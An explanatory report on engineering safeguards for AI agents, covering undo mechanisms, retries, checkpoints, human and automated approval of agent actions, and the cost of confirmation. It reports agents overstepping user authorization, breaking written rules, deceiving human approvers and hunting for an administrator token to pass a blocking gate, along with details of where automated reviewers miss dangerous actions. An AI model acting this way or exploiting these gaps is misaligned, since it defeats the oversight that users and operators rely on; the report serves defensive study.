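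The delay helps only if someone or something checks the queue. If the shop's bookkeeper looks at refunds only on Fridays, a ten-minute delay postpones every refund without catching any mistakes. In the example of the faulty update that issued 20 wrong refunds a minute, the owner's alert wouldn't have gone off during the delay, because the balance doesn't fall until refunds leave the queue. The shop would need a program that freezes the queue when too many refunds arrive at once. The program should also recheck each order before releasing the refund, since the customer may have found the parcel.

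### Limiting amounts and permissions

A *cap* lets an agent act freely up to a limit. Before each refund, the payment software adds the amount to a running total and refuses the refund if the total would exceed the limit. All copies of the agent must share one total, because two copies with separate totals could together pay out twice the limit. Two requests can also exceed the limit if both read the total before either has updated it. Caps also block legitimate actions. If a courier loses a van with 30 of the shop's parcels, a limit of 20 refunds a day leaves ten customers waiting.

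Credentials can have limits too. OpenAI describes a system that issues each task a token that records who requested the task and what it permits. The harness exchanges this token for a narrower credential that soon expires and allows only one kind of action on one resource. If the credential stays out of the model's conversation, hidden instructions can't make the model reveal it.

The agent can still misuse a credential before it expires. The outside service must also offer permissions narrow enough for the task. When PocketOS needed a token that could manage only web domains, Railway didn't offer one.

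A company can also let an agent propose actions and have a separate program, with its own credentials, carry them out. For example, a coding agent submits a change, the program runs the tests, and only the program can publish the change. This protection disappears if the agent can edit the tests or the program's rules. Even if it can't, weak tests can miss errors. A test that checks whether a website loads won't reveal that the site charges customers twice.

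### A trip that fails halfway

Many tasks are useful only if every step succeeds. Databases handle this with *transactions*, groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. An airline, a hotel and a railway rarely share a system that could do the same for their bookings. The usual substitute is a *saga*, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced in 1987. A saga pairs each step with a compensating action, such as cancelling a booking. If a later step fails, the saga runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

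*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to language-model agents. Its example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne. Suppose the hotel in Cologne turns out to be full.

| Step | Booking | Result | Compensation | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flight to Berlin | Booked | Cancel third | The airline's fee |
| 2 | Hotel in Berlin | Booked | Cancel second | A charge under the hotel's policy |
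| 3 | Train to Cologne | Booked | Cancel first | A charge under the railway's policy |
| 4 | Hotel in Cologne | No room | None | Nothing |
| 5 | Flight home | Not attempted | None | Nothing |

The traveller now has no trip and may owe three fees, and the agent replans the affected part. Booking the scarcest room first and leaving non-refundable tickets until last would reduce the likely cost. Chang and Geng tested models from early 2025 on planning problems, such as coordinating a family's Thanksgiving dinner, so their experiments don't show how reliably an agent cancels real bookings.

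Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, used ordinary software to undo an agent's steps. RAC logs every tool call. If a call fails, RAC retries it, then looks for an alternative. If neither works, it runs a compensating action for each logged step, in reverse order. Developers can list which tool undoes which, and a language model guesses any pairs they leave out.

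In one test, agents had to book flights for three people, and the third booking always failed. The correct response was to cancel the first two. RAC did this in two of three runs, SagaLLM in one and ordinary agents in none. When the researchers switched to GPT-5.4, a stronger model, every system failed all three runs. Three runs per system are too few to rank them, but the stronger model didn't solve the problem.

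Compensations are actions too, and an agent can take too many of them. Perera and colleagues ran SagaLLM without its usual limits on a scheduling task that had become impossible. It went through ten rounds of replanning and made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it stopped. The researchers had to modify the published code to run it, so the original might behave differently, but a cap on compensations still seems wise.

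RAC assumes that a tool with no known undo has no side effects. If the agent had already emailed the travellers, RAC would cancel their flights but send no correction.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) instead holds back actions that nobody can undo. In the paper's example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. Atomix makes the reservations immediately but queues the email. If the flight reservation fails, it cancels the other reservations and discards the email. The researchers tested each method with 500 emails that it should not send, because the task had failed or the agent had dropped that plan.

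| Method | Emails wrongly sent, of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga | 400 |
| Atomix, with the email misclassified | 300 |
| Restart from a saved state | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |

Every method also delivered all 500 emails it should have sent. Atomix's score of zero wrong emails follows almost directly from its design. The 300 is more informative because it shows how much depends on someone classifying each tool correctly. Two other methods also sent no wrong emails, but they needed 30 and 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. The added delay is only microseconds.

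Atomix can't hold an email if the next step depends on the reply. If a task ends with two held emails, the second may fail after the first has gone out.

A check at the end of a task can catch steps that are harmless on their own but harmful together. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent investigating an outage. The agent reads a log containing a secret key, summarises the log and prepares a message for the team's chat. The Cordon system makes file changes in a hidden copy, holds messages in an outbox and records which data went into each. It checks the whole task before releasing anything, and this check would reveal that the key could reach the chat through the summary.

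In 45 risky workflows, Cordon intercepted every harmful action before it took effect, while stand-ins for existing defences intercepted 14. The researchers designed the workflows around combined risks, so the difference would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Cordon can also hold an action for a person's approval, so it doesn't remove confirmation entirely.

Rollback mechanisms are still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep memory between tasks, found one in only 27 of 435 works.

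### When a retry pays twice

Suppose the shop's agent requests a $50 refund through Stripe. Stripe creates it, but the connection drops before the response arrives. The harness reports a timeout, the agent tries again, and the customer receives $100.

An *idempotency key* can prevent a retry from repeating an action. The harness attaches the same unique identifier to every attempt, and a server that has already acted on that identifier returns the earlier result instead of acting again. Stripe supports such keys. If a service doesn't, the harness can check whether the action has already happened before it retries.

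In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) tested keys and checks together in 300 runs with Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. One task was to activate a customer's account and send a single welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. The simulated tools sometimes timed out after acting, showed old data or did only part of the job. After an unclear result, the software checked the current state and allowed one retry only if the action hadn't happened. The researchers told the comparison agent to retry without checking and to leave out the keys.

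The table shows the share of runs in which the agent repeated an action it should have taken once.

| Chance of a timeout | Accounts, no checks | Accounts, with checks | Invoices, no checks | Invoices, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| 20% | 44% | 16% | 52% | 16% |
| 35% | 72% | 20% | 76% | 20% |

Each figure comes from only 25 runs. The paper reports all six reductions as significant, but by its own figures, the reductions for accounts at the two lower fault levels narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold. At the highest fault level, the agent with checks completed every account task, but a fifth of those runs contained a duplicate, which a team measuring only completed tasks would miss.

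Most of the benefit came from checking. In a separate comparison, an agent that checked but never retried completed about 80% of tasks and produced duplicates in 20%. The agent that checked and then retried completed about 72%, with duplicates in 28%. If a payment's status is still unclear after a check, stopping and reporting the problem is therefore safer than trying again.

### When a restored agent repeats itself

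Many harnesses save *checkpoints*, records of an agent's conversation and progress that let it resume after a crash. Restoring a checkpoint resets the agent but does not reverse a payment the agent has already made.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sends $500 to Bob under a random reference number, then requests a receipt from a service Bob controls. The service returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent, and the harness restores the checkpoint from before the transfer. The model then generates a new reference number, so the bank treats the second request as a new payment and Bob receives $1,000 in total. In a simulation with Claude Code and Qwen3-32B, the agent paid twice in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one.

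The keys from the retry study might not prevent a duplicate payment after a restart, because the software calculates them partly from the request's contents and the time. The key changes if the model words the request differently or the restart takes long enough. The harness should create the key once for each intended payment and store it where a restore can't reset it.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also bring back a used approval. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data and the agent deletes it. A dishonest employee then restores the agent to the moment after the approval and tells it to delete another customer's data. Zheng and colleagues found that this worked in both attempts when the server checked only the approval's digital signature, but failed when the server kept a list of used approvals.

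In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) found that one approval can trigger the same action several times, even without an attacker. When several processes resumed the same paused run at once, all of them carried out the approved action in 36 of 40 test configurations. Letting only the first process claim the approval fixed the problem. Khan tested five frameworks for building agents, and no two behaved alike when resuming. CrewAI's documentation says that completed work doesn't run again after a restore, but in Khan's tests it did.

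Changing when the harness records its progress doesn't solve the problem. If the harness acts first and crashes before recording the action, it repeats the action when it resumes. If it records the action first and crashes before acting, it skips an action that never happened. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, interrupted 96 workflows between these two steps. Recovery failed in 90 of them when the harness acted first and in 93 when it recorded first.

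These rates don't show how often crashes happen at that moment. Wu and colleagues also restored checkpoints in 1,735 runs of standard benchmark tasks. In 40 runs (2.3%), the restored agent had no record of an outside effect that was still in place, but few of the tasks had lasting outside effects.

tianpan.co's *The Write Side of the Agent* recommends writing a log entry before each change and marking it complete afterwards, so the harness can check any action whose entry is unmarked before it continues. Zheng and colleagues propose a system called ACRFence, which would keep a log of irreversible calls outside the checkpoint and have a language model compare each new call with it. ACRFence would return the recorded answer if the new call matches an old one, and block the call if the recipient has changed. They haven't built or tested it.

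### How much confirmation can engineering replace?

Technical safeguards can probably replace confirmation for most of what agents do, since few of their actions are irreversible. Zhai and colleagues suggest changing the tools to make actions easier to undo, for example by adding ways to cancel, making actions reversible by default or leaving irreversible steps until last. In the shop, working copies would protect the spreadsheets, a cap would limit the refunds, and the warehouse could still cancel parcels until 4 p.m., so nobody would have to approve these actions in advance.

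Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of companies in which 79% of respondents had reversed an agent's action. But 42% reported losing revenue because of agent failures, so being able to undo actions didn't prevent every loss.

Disclosure is the hardest problem to solve without asking a person. Holding an email in a queue helps only if an automated check detects what is wrong with it. A password filter, for example, would have let through the calendar agent's email about a medical appointment.

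These methods are also limited because outside parties may see an effect before the task is complete. In the Atomix example, the hotel has already set aside a room while the agent is still trying to book the flight.

Setting up these safeguards takes work for every tool. Seventeen lines of code are quick to write, but someone has to know whether the tool's effect can be undone. In the Atomix test, getting this wrong let 300 of 500 emails go out. The checks in the retry study require a separate definition of success for each task. If an agent uses a tool only twice a month, asking a person may take less work.

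People also turn safeguards off, as Grigorev did when he let his agent run Terraform's "destroy" command. OpenAI warns that safeguards that make legitimate work difficult can push users towards tools with weaker controls, though it gives no figures. Users are unlikely to notice the 5 milliseconds that Sandlock adds, but they may well switch off a full copy that adds almost two seconds to every command.

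## Who catches a dangerous action?

When no technical limit blocks a dangerous action, it is stopped only if a person rejects it, an automated reviewer blocks it, or the agent recognises that it is about to exceed its instructions and stops. All three miss many dangerous actions. In the largest direct comparison, software caught far more than people did, though the company that sells the software ran the test.

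### People who approve one command after another

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 testers, whom a research firm hired for a coding study. They approved the agent's commands as they worked in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, whatever the tester answered.

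Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Some of this drop may be because people who click quickly see more prompts, so they make up a larger share of the testers who get that far.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% if one command in 100 were dangerous. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. Although they may reject a plan only because they wanted a different design, they must have read enough of it to disagree.

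Psychologists call the loss of attention through repetition *habituation*. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, cite research that found habituation to security warnings. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about permission requests from agents. How closely participants checked requests depended on trust, time pressure and the importance of the task, as well as on what the action could do. The researchers warn that someone who keeps approving the same kind of request may be doing so from fatigue rather than agreement.

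Harnesses often treat such approvals as a lasting preference, for example by offering a "don't ask again" button. By Anthropic's count, 62% of Claude Code users have clicked that button for shell commands or have used the mode that skips permission checks. A quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without looking for evidence against it. It would explain why people who check an agent's work carefully can still approve its actions with little scrutiny. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Reviewing the finished code won't reveal that the agent ran a command that read a password while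 producing it.

Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. Perhaps heavy users both hear of more incidents and click through more prompts. The survey data are self-reported, and the sample doesn't represent developers in general. Wu and colleagues also cite usage records in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Those users had moved from approving each step to watching the agent work.

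Even an attentive person may not have enough information to decide whether to approve an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script.

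#### When the prompt is in plain language

People did much better in an experiment that described actions in everyday words. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading recent bank transactions. Yan compared three ways of giving permission.

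| Who decided | Unrequested actions blocked | Permission prompts per person |
|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 59.6% | 18 |
| A model, which referred doubtful actions to the person | 53.9% | 10 |
| Rules the person had set in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") | 39.6% | 10.9 |

In the second group, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to people, who approved 46% of them. In the third group, people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. All three groups reported a strong sense of control.

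Some of these approvals were probably sensible. Nearly everybody let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which a traveller might welcome. In the group that decided every action, only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Yan counted both as overreach because neither was part of the task.

The gap between 60% in this experiment and 13.6% in Anthropic's has several likely causes. Yan's participants saw amounts and recipients in plain language, while Anthropic's testers saw commands. Yan's session had only 18 actions, so nobody had to review dozens of prompts. Seven of the 18 were unrequested, so participants soon had reason to look for more. Dangerous commands are much rarer in real work, which makes them harder to spot.

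*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited supply that each request reduces. In its model, sending a person more actions to review can make a system less safe. The paper didn't test this on people, but Anthropic's rates illustrate the idea. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day, five of them dangerous. A tired reviewer who sees all 500 and stops 5% of the dangerous ones catches about one every four days. If software first picks out 20 actions, including four of the dangerous ones, and a fresher reviewer stops 17% of those four, the reviewer catches about two every three days, though most dangerous actions still get through in both cases.

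### What the second model sees

The automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic calls a classifier, skips read-only actions and most edits inside the project. It checks nearly everything else, including shell commands and web requests.

The check has two stages. In the first, the classifier answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the classifier examines the same material again, reasoning step by step before it decides. The brief first stage saves compute, and the second allows harmless actions that the first would have blocked.

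Anthropic published error rates for both stages in March 2026. It measured false alarms on 10,000 of its employees' tool calls and misses on 52 real overeager actions.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second look removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets more than twice as many dangerous actions through. The sample has only 52 actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. It also includes only actions that an employee refused or a later check flagged, so it leaves out those that nobody noticed.

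In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. A user who writes "clean up the PR" (pull request) hasn't agreed to a force-push that overwrites the team's history.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, and the results because they may contain hidden instructions. As a result, the classifier sometimes lacks a fact it needs. For example, if the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't check whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

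Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, describes a partial remedy for one such case. Before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, Claude Code itself checks for such work and passes the result to the classifier. The classifier also reads the project's standing instructions to the agent.

A user can add limits in conversation, such as "don't push", and the classifier will enforce them. But it finds these limits by rereading the conversation at each check, so a limit is lost if compaction removes it, as apparently happened to Summer Yue's instruction to wait for approval. Anthropic recommends a fixed "deny" rule for anything that must never happen.

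When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The user then has to judge an agent that has just made several suspicious attempts, and approving one action turns auto mode back on. When no user is available, the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working.

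### How much does the miss rate depend on the test?

A classifier that does well on obvious dangers can still do badly on ambiguous requests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April with 128 deliberately vague requests, such as cancelling "the stale jobs" when some belonged to other people. Auto mode's miss rates ranged from 5.7% to 81% in different tests.

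| Dangerous actions | Number | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Invented attempts to send out data (Anthropic, March) | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Planted commands (Anthropic, August) | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real overeager actions (Anthropic, March) | 52 | 17% |
| Actions beyond a vague request (Ji and colleagues, April) | 142 | 81% |

Part of the 81% comes from edits inside the project, which the classifier never checks. It missed 70% of the unsafe actions it did check and blocked 32% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues stress that their figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Anthropic has since changed the classifier's model and rules, so today's rates may be lower.

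The text of a command doesn't reveal harm hidden inside the program it runs. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", a command that usually deletes temporary files. What it deletes depends on a file in the project, so in another project the same command can remove the source code and its history.

The researchers built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool destroys a file, each paired with a harmless version that uses the same request and command. Without a reviewer, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 62.7% with Claude Code's auto mode. The researchers ran auto mode's rules on an OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and used a Chinese model as the agent, so the result reflects the method more than Anthropic's product.

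The paper's own system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy without a network connection. It records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted. A model compares this record with the user's request, and Caper keeps the result or restores the copy. Caper reduced harm to 7.8% of the dangerous tasks and blocked only 1% of the harmless twins.

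Without the report, the same model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. Asking it to predict the effects from the project's files reduced the harm but left the false alarm rate at 61.8%. So the model mainly lacked evidence, and stricter instructions would also have blocked more harmless commands.

Caper's reviewer took a median of 3.2 seconds per decision, about as long as a reviewer without the report. The method works only where a copy can substitute for the real system. It can show that a script tries to contact a server, but nobody can try out a payment or an email to a customer this way and then undo it.

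### Does the automated reviewer beat a person?

In Anthropic's August study, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands, or 89.0%, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. If each command had needed approval from both, the share blocked would have risen to 89.6%.

A gap that large is unlikely to come from chance, but it may not carry over to other settings. Anthropic designed the study and has an interest in the outcome, because longer uninterrupted runs make its agents more useful. The testers weren't protecting their own work and lost nothing if they answered wrongly. A developer whose customer database is at risk might read more carefully. The planted commands were also "clearly dangerous", whereas a real overeager action often looks like sensible problem-solving.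 Anthropic's report doesn't include the rate at which each side stopped harmless commands in this test.

Anthropic also compared manually approved sessions with auto mode sessions, using real data from May and June 2026. Its safety system had flagged the sessions, which came from users who let the company study their data. A model graded the harm from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Harm of at least that level that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

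These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety system flags. Suppose 10,000 sessions in each mode include 24 serious cases, all of which the system flags. If it flags 1,000 auto mode sessions in total but only 381 manual ones, the shares are 2.4% and 6.3%, although both modes are equally dangerous.

Users also chose their own mode. If they kept manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic advises, those sessions would contain more serious harm even if the reviewing was better. Many people who approve commands manually also have standing rules that let some commands run without approval. In June, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands, so some of the harm may have come from commands that nobody reviewed.

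The same announcement includes prompt injection tests that Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 attacks ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off, so the reviewer had almost nothing to catch. The results for OpenAI's Codex show more clearly what a reviewer can add. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attacks succeeded without restrictions and 5.83% with the automated reviewer, a reduction of more than two thirds. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer.

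#### Where Anthropic still recommends a person

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, 2026. By November 12 it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. In March it wrote that auto mode is not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review" for these changes, and it warns in its documentation that the mode "does not guarantee safety". The August study measured people clicking through many routine prompts, which is very different from an engineer checking one planned change to a live database, so it doesn't test this advice.

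Some of Anthropic's customers require human review at similar points. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a company blog post, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who checks every tool call when an agent works on live infrastructure. At Garner Health, a manager configured auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his coding but reads the agent's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. Because Anthropic chose these customers to promote the product, the limits they set are more informative than their praise for it.

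### How often do agents restrain themselves?

PocketOS's agent broke a written rule against destructive commands, but one case can't show how often agents do this. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the frequency in simulated tasks in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. The researchers, mainly from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, collected 44 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its user's instructions and developed them into 286 tasks. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and allows it to consult a forum, but the agent oversteps if it posts there under the user's name.

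Nothing in the test environment blocked the forbidden action, and every task could be finished without it. The agent could also ask a simulated user, who answered questions and refused any proposal to overstep. The test comprised 6,864 runs of four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses. The agent exceeded its authority in 19.2% of the runs.

| Runs compared | Agent overstepped |
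|---|---|
| Best and worst combination of model, effort and harness | 10.5% and 26.6% |
| Low and high reasoning effort | 19.3% and 19.1% |
| Hidden malicious instructions and ordinary pressures | 17.6% and 23.5% |
| Overstepping would and would not cause direct harm | 17.9% and 20.8% |
| Agent did and did not ask the user before finishing | 14.0% and 21.6% |

More reasoning didn't reduce overstepping overall. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped less at high reasoning effort in all three harnesses, while Claude Sonnet 5 overstepped more in all three. None of the twelve comparisons was statistically reliable by itself.

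Agents were hardly more careful when overstepping would cause direct harm, and that difference could be due to chance. A user can't tell from a completed task whether the agent overstepped, because agents overstepped in 19.1% of the runs in which they completed the task.

Agents that asked before finishing overstepped less often, even after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, effort and type of task. This doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, since a model may ask more readily when a boundary is obvious. Agents asked in 31.8% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 asked most often, in 45.6% of its runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often, in 8.3%. Agents still overstepped in one in seven of the runs where they asked. The simulated user never agreed to an overstep, so these agents had either asked about something else or ignored the answer.

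Every task contained a temptation, so the 19.2% isn't a forecast for ordinary work. It also includes oversteps that did little damage, such as adding a reaction to the user's own pull request without permission. But it may miss others, because the researchers counted only the oversteps they had listed for each task. Unlike real users, the simulated user always answered.

In a smaller test, agents overstepped less often. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) gave four coding agents tasks with boundaries they weren't supposed to cross. With neutral instructions and nothing to block them, they crossed one in 4 of 60 runs.

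Without a reviewer, models differ widely in how often they cause harm. Wu, Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2 caused harm in 52.7% of 682 coding tasks with built-in dangers, and GLM-5.3-Flash in 19.7%. Adding Caper, the best reviewer, to GLM-5.3-Flash lowered its rate to 6.7%. Choosing the better model therefore reduced the rate by 33 percentage points, compared with 13 for adding the reviewer.

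The same researchers tested whether an agent can correct its own mistakes after acting. A system called YoloFS showed the agent a summary of its file changes after each command and let it reverse them. In the 102 tasks with destructive tools, the agent reversed something in 66 runs. In the other 36 it reversed nothing, and 33 of those ended in harm. On the 682 coding tasks, this method did slightly worse than no review (21.2% against 19.7%). Reversing a file change also can't take back a password that has already left the computer.

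Agents can also pressure the person who is supposed to stop them. Liu and Gold report in *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* that Britain's AI Security Institute found tested models using deception to pressure a human approver.

A refusal from software is harder to get around, but an agent may keep trying. When *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* put a gate in front of the forbidden operations, no agent got through, though agents tried in 5 of 90 steps. The gate refused one of them, a DeepSeek model in the OpenCode harness, seven times. The agent was trying to clear a calendar lock and used every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup file.

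## Where should confirmation be required?

People let most dangerous actions through, and every request for approval takes up their time. A confirmation is worth having only if it prevents more loss than it costs. A company can estimate this for each commit point from four numbers:

- *p*, the chance that the action is wrong
- *d*, the share of wrong actions that the reviewer stops
- *L*, the loss that remains after any recovery
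- *c*, the cost of one confirmation, including the reviewer's time, the delay and any good actions the reviewer blocks

Without confirmation, the expected loss per action is p × L. With it, the reviewer still misses some wrong actions and the company pays *c* every time, so the expected total is p × (1 − d) × L + c. Confirmation is the cheaper option when

p × d × L > c

### The break-even loss

Dividing by p × d gives the smallest loss that justifies confirmation, L = c / (p × d). For illustration, the table assumes that one action in 1,000 is wrong and that each confirmation costs $1. The catch rates come from Anthropic's August study and Yan's experiment with plain-language requests.

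| Reviewer | *d* | Confirmation pays if *L* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | 0.05 | $20,000 |
| Anthropic's testers on average | 0.136 | $7,350 |
| Yan's participants, deciding every action | 0.596 | $1,680 |
| Claude Code's automated reviewer | 0.89 | $1,120 |

The dollar could include 50 cents for thirty seconds of a person's time at $60 an hour and 30 cents for the wait. The other 20 cents could come from wrong rejections, if the reviewer rejects 1% of good actions and each rejection costs $20 to sort out.

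Interruptions may delay work by more than the seconds they take. Anthropic reports that at companies that adopted auto mode, people who use it complete about 25% more code changes, though this may be partly because productive programmers are quicker to switch it on.

An automated reviewer costs far less than a dollar per action. If the computing costs one cent and false alarms add another, the break-even loss falls from $1,120 to about $22. Many actions that don't justify interrupting a person therefore justify an automated check.

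In Anthropic's study, adding the testers after the automated reviewer would have stopped only another 0.57% of the planted commands. With the same *p* and *c*, having someone click through everything the automated reviewer allows would be worth the cost only for losses above about $175,000. Someone who sees a few requests a day, and can understand them, should do better than the testers.

### How extra prompts can reduce protection

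The formula treats *d* as fixed, but it probably falls as the number of prompts rises. Suppose a company's agent makes ten large payments a day, each of which could lose $50,000, and takes 90 routine actions, each of which could lose $100. One in 1,000 of each kind is wrong. The company can require confirmation for the payments alone or for all 100 actions.

If it asks only about the payments, the reviewer stays alert and stops 17% of the wrong ones. This prevents an expected loss of 10 × 0.001 × 0.17 × $50,000 = $85 a day, at a cost of $10. Now suppose it asks about all 100 actions, and the reviewer stops 17% of the wrong ones among the first 50 and 5% among the rest, for an average of 11%. The confirmations then prevent an expected loss of only $56 a day and cost $100.

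The 90 extra prompts add almost no protection because the routine actions they cover account for only $9 of the $509 in expected daily losses. They also make the reviewer worse at checking the payments. At these catch rates, the extra prompts would improve protection only if they covered at least 55% as much expected loss as the first ten.

The real drop may be smaller, because a reviewer might notice a $50,000 payment among small requests. A company can help reviewers by making the few serious requests look different from the rest.

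### What goes into the loss

Reversibility, blast radius and oversight latency all affect *L*. Let *H* be the harm if nobody repairs anything, *q* the chance that someone notices in time and the repair works, and *R* the cost of a successful repair, including any harm it leaves behind. Then

L = (1 − q) × H + q × R

An enforced limit lowers *H*. A slow response can raise *H*, because the harm keeps growing, and it lowers *q*, because the undo window may close first.

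Take the shop's agent, which can change a supplier's bank details. Suppose a fraudster gets it to enter a false account, and three monthly invoices of $2,000 go there before the supplier complains. *H* is $6,000. If there is a 10% chance that someone notices before the first payment, and correcting the entry costs $50, then

L = 0.9 × $6,000 + 0.1 × $50 = $5,405

If the bookkeeper compared all changed accounts with the old ones before every payment run, *q* might rise to 90% and *L* would fall to $645, though the action would be just as reversible as before. If the bank instead limited payments to a new account to $500 in total until the supplier confirmed a payment, *L* would be $455 even with a 10% chance of noticing.

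*R* is often too low in such estimates. PocketOS got its data back, but its customers spent a weekend without their bookings. Waghmare and Sufi write that an undo command is not enough to justify letting an agent act alone. They ask for the saved state, the authority to restore it, a tested way of doing so, protection for later work, and no irreversible effects outside the system. A company that does not meet all of these conditions should lower *q*.

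### When the average is a poor guide

A 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $100,000 has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $10, but losing $100,000 would close a shop with $30,000 in the bank. If the shop's agent takes 1,000 actions a year that each carry this risk, the chance of at least one such loss in a year is about 9.5%.

With a reviewer who stops 13.6% of errors, p × d × L is $1.36, so a $1 confirmation just pays for itself. But that confirmation lowers the yearly chance of ruin only to 8.3%. Even the automated reviewer, which stops 89% of errors, would leave a chance of about 1.1%. The shop needs a bank limit that makes a loss of that size impossible. For such losses, Microsoft's advice to rank risks by impact alone is better than the formula.

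A company can easily leave harm to other people, such as the police who received the false murder tip, out of its estimate of *L* because it doesn't bear that harm. It can include their losses, but they still haven't consented to the risk, and money is a poor measure of an injury or an exposed medical record. Some actions that could harm outsiders should therefore be off limits to the agent, whatever result the formula gives.

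The error rate, *p*, is often unknown. If an agent has made 1,000 payments without an error, a standard statistical rule puts the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for *p* at about three in 1,000. Suppose each error would cost $10,000 and the reviewer stops 13.6% of errors. If the true rate is three in 1,000, each confirmation prevents an expected loss of $4.08. If the true rate is one in 10,000, each confirmation prevents an expected loss of only 14 cents. The agent's record is consistent with both rates, so it isn't enough to determine whether a confirmation is worth $1.

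Past errors are even less useful for predicting attacks, because attackers change their methods until one works. The agent in the Freysa game turned down 481 attempts and then gave away its whole fund. A model update can also change *p* suddenly.

When *p* is unknown, it helps to turn the formula round and ask how often the agent would have to be wrong for confirmation to pay:

p = c / (d × L)

People who can't estimate an error rate may still have a clear view on whether it is above or below one in 30.

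### Four decisions for the shop

The table applies this to four tools from the shop's inventory, with sending email split into two cases. The table uses a *d* of 0.6, close to the best result in Yan's experiment, on the assumption that the owner sees few requests and reads them in plain language. All the losses are guesses that a real shop would replace with its own figures.

| Action | *L* | *c* | *d* | Confirmation pays if errors exceed | Decision |
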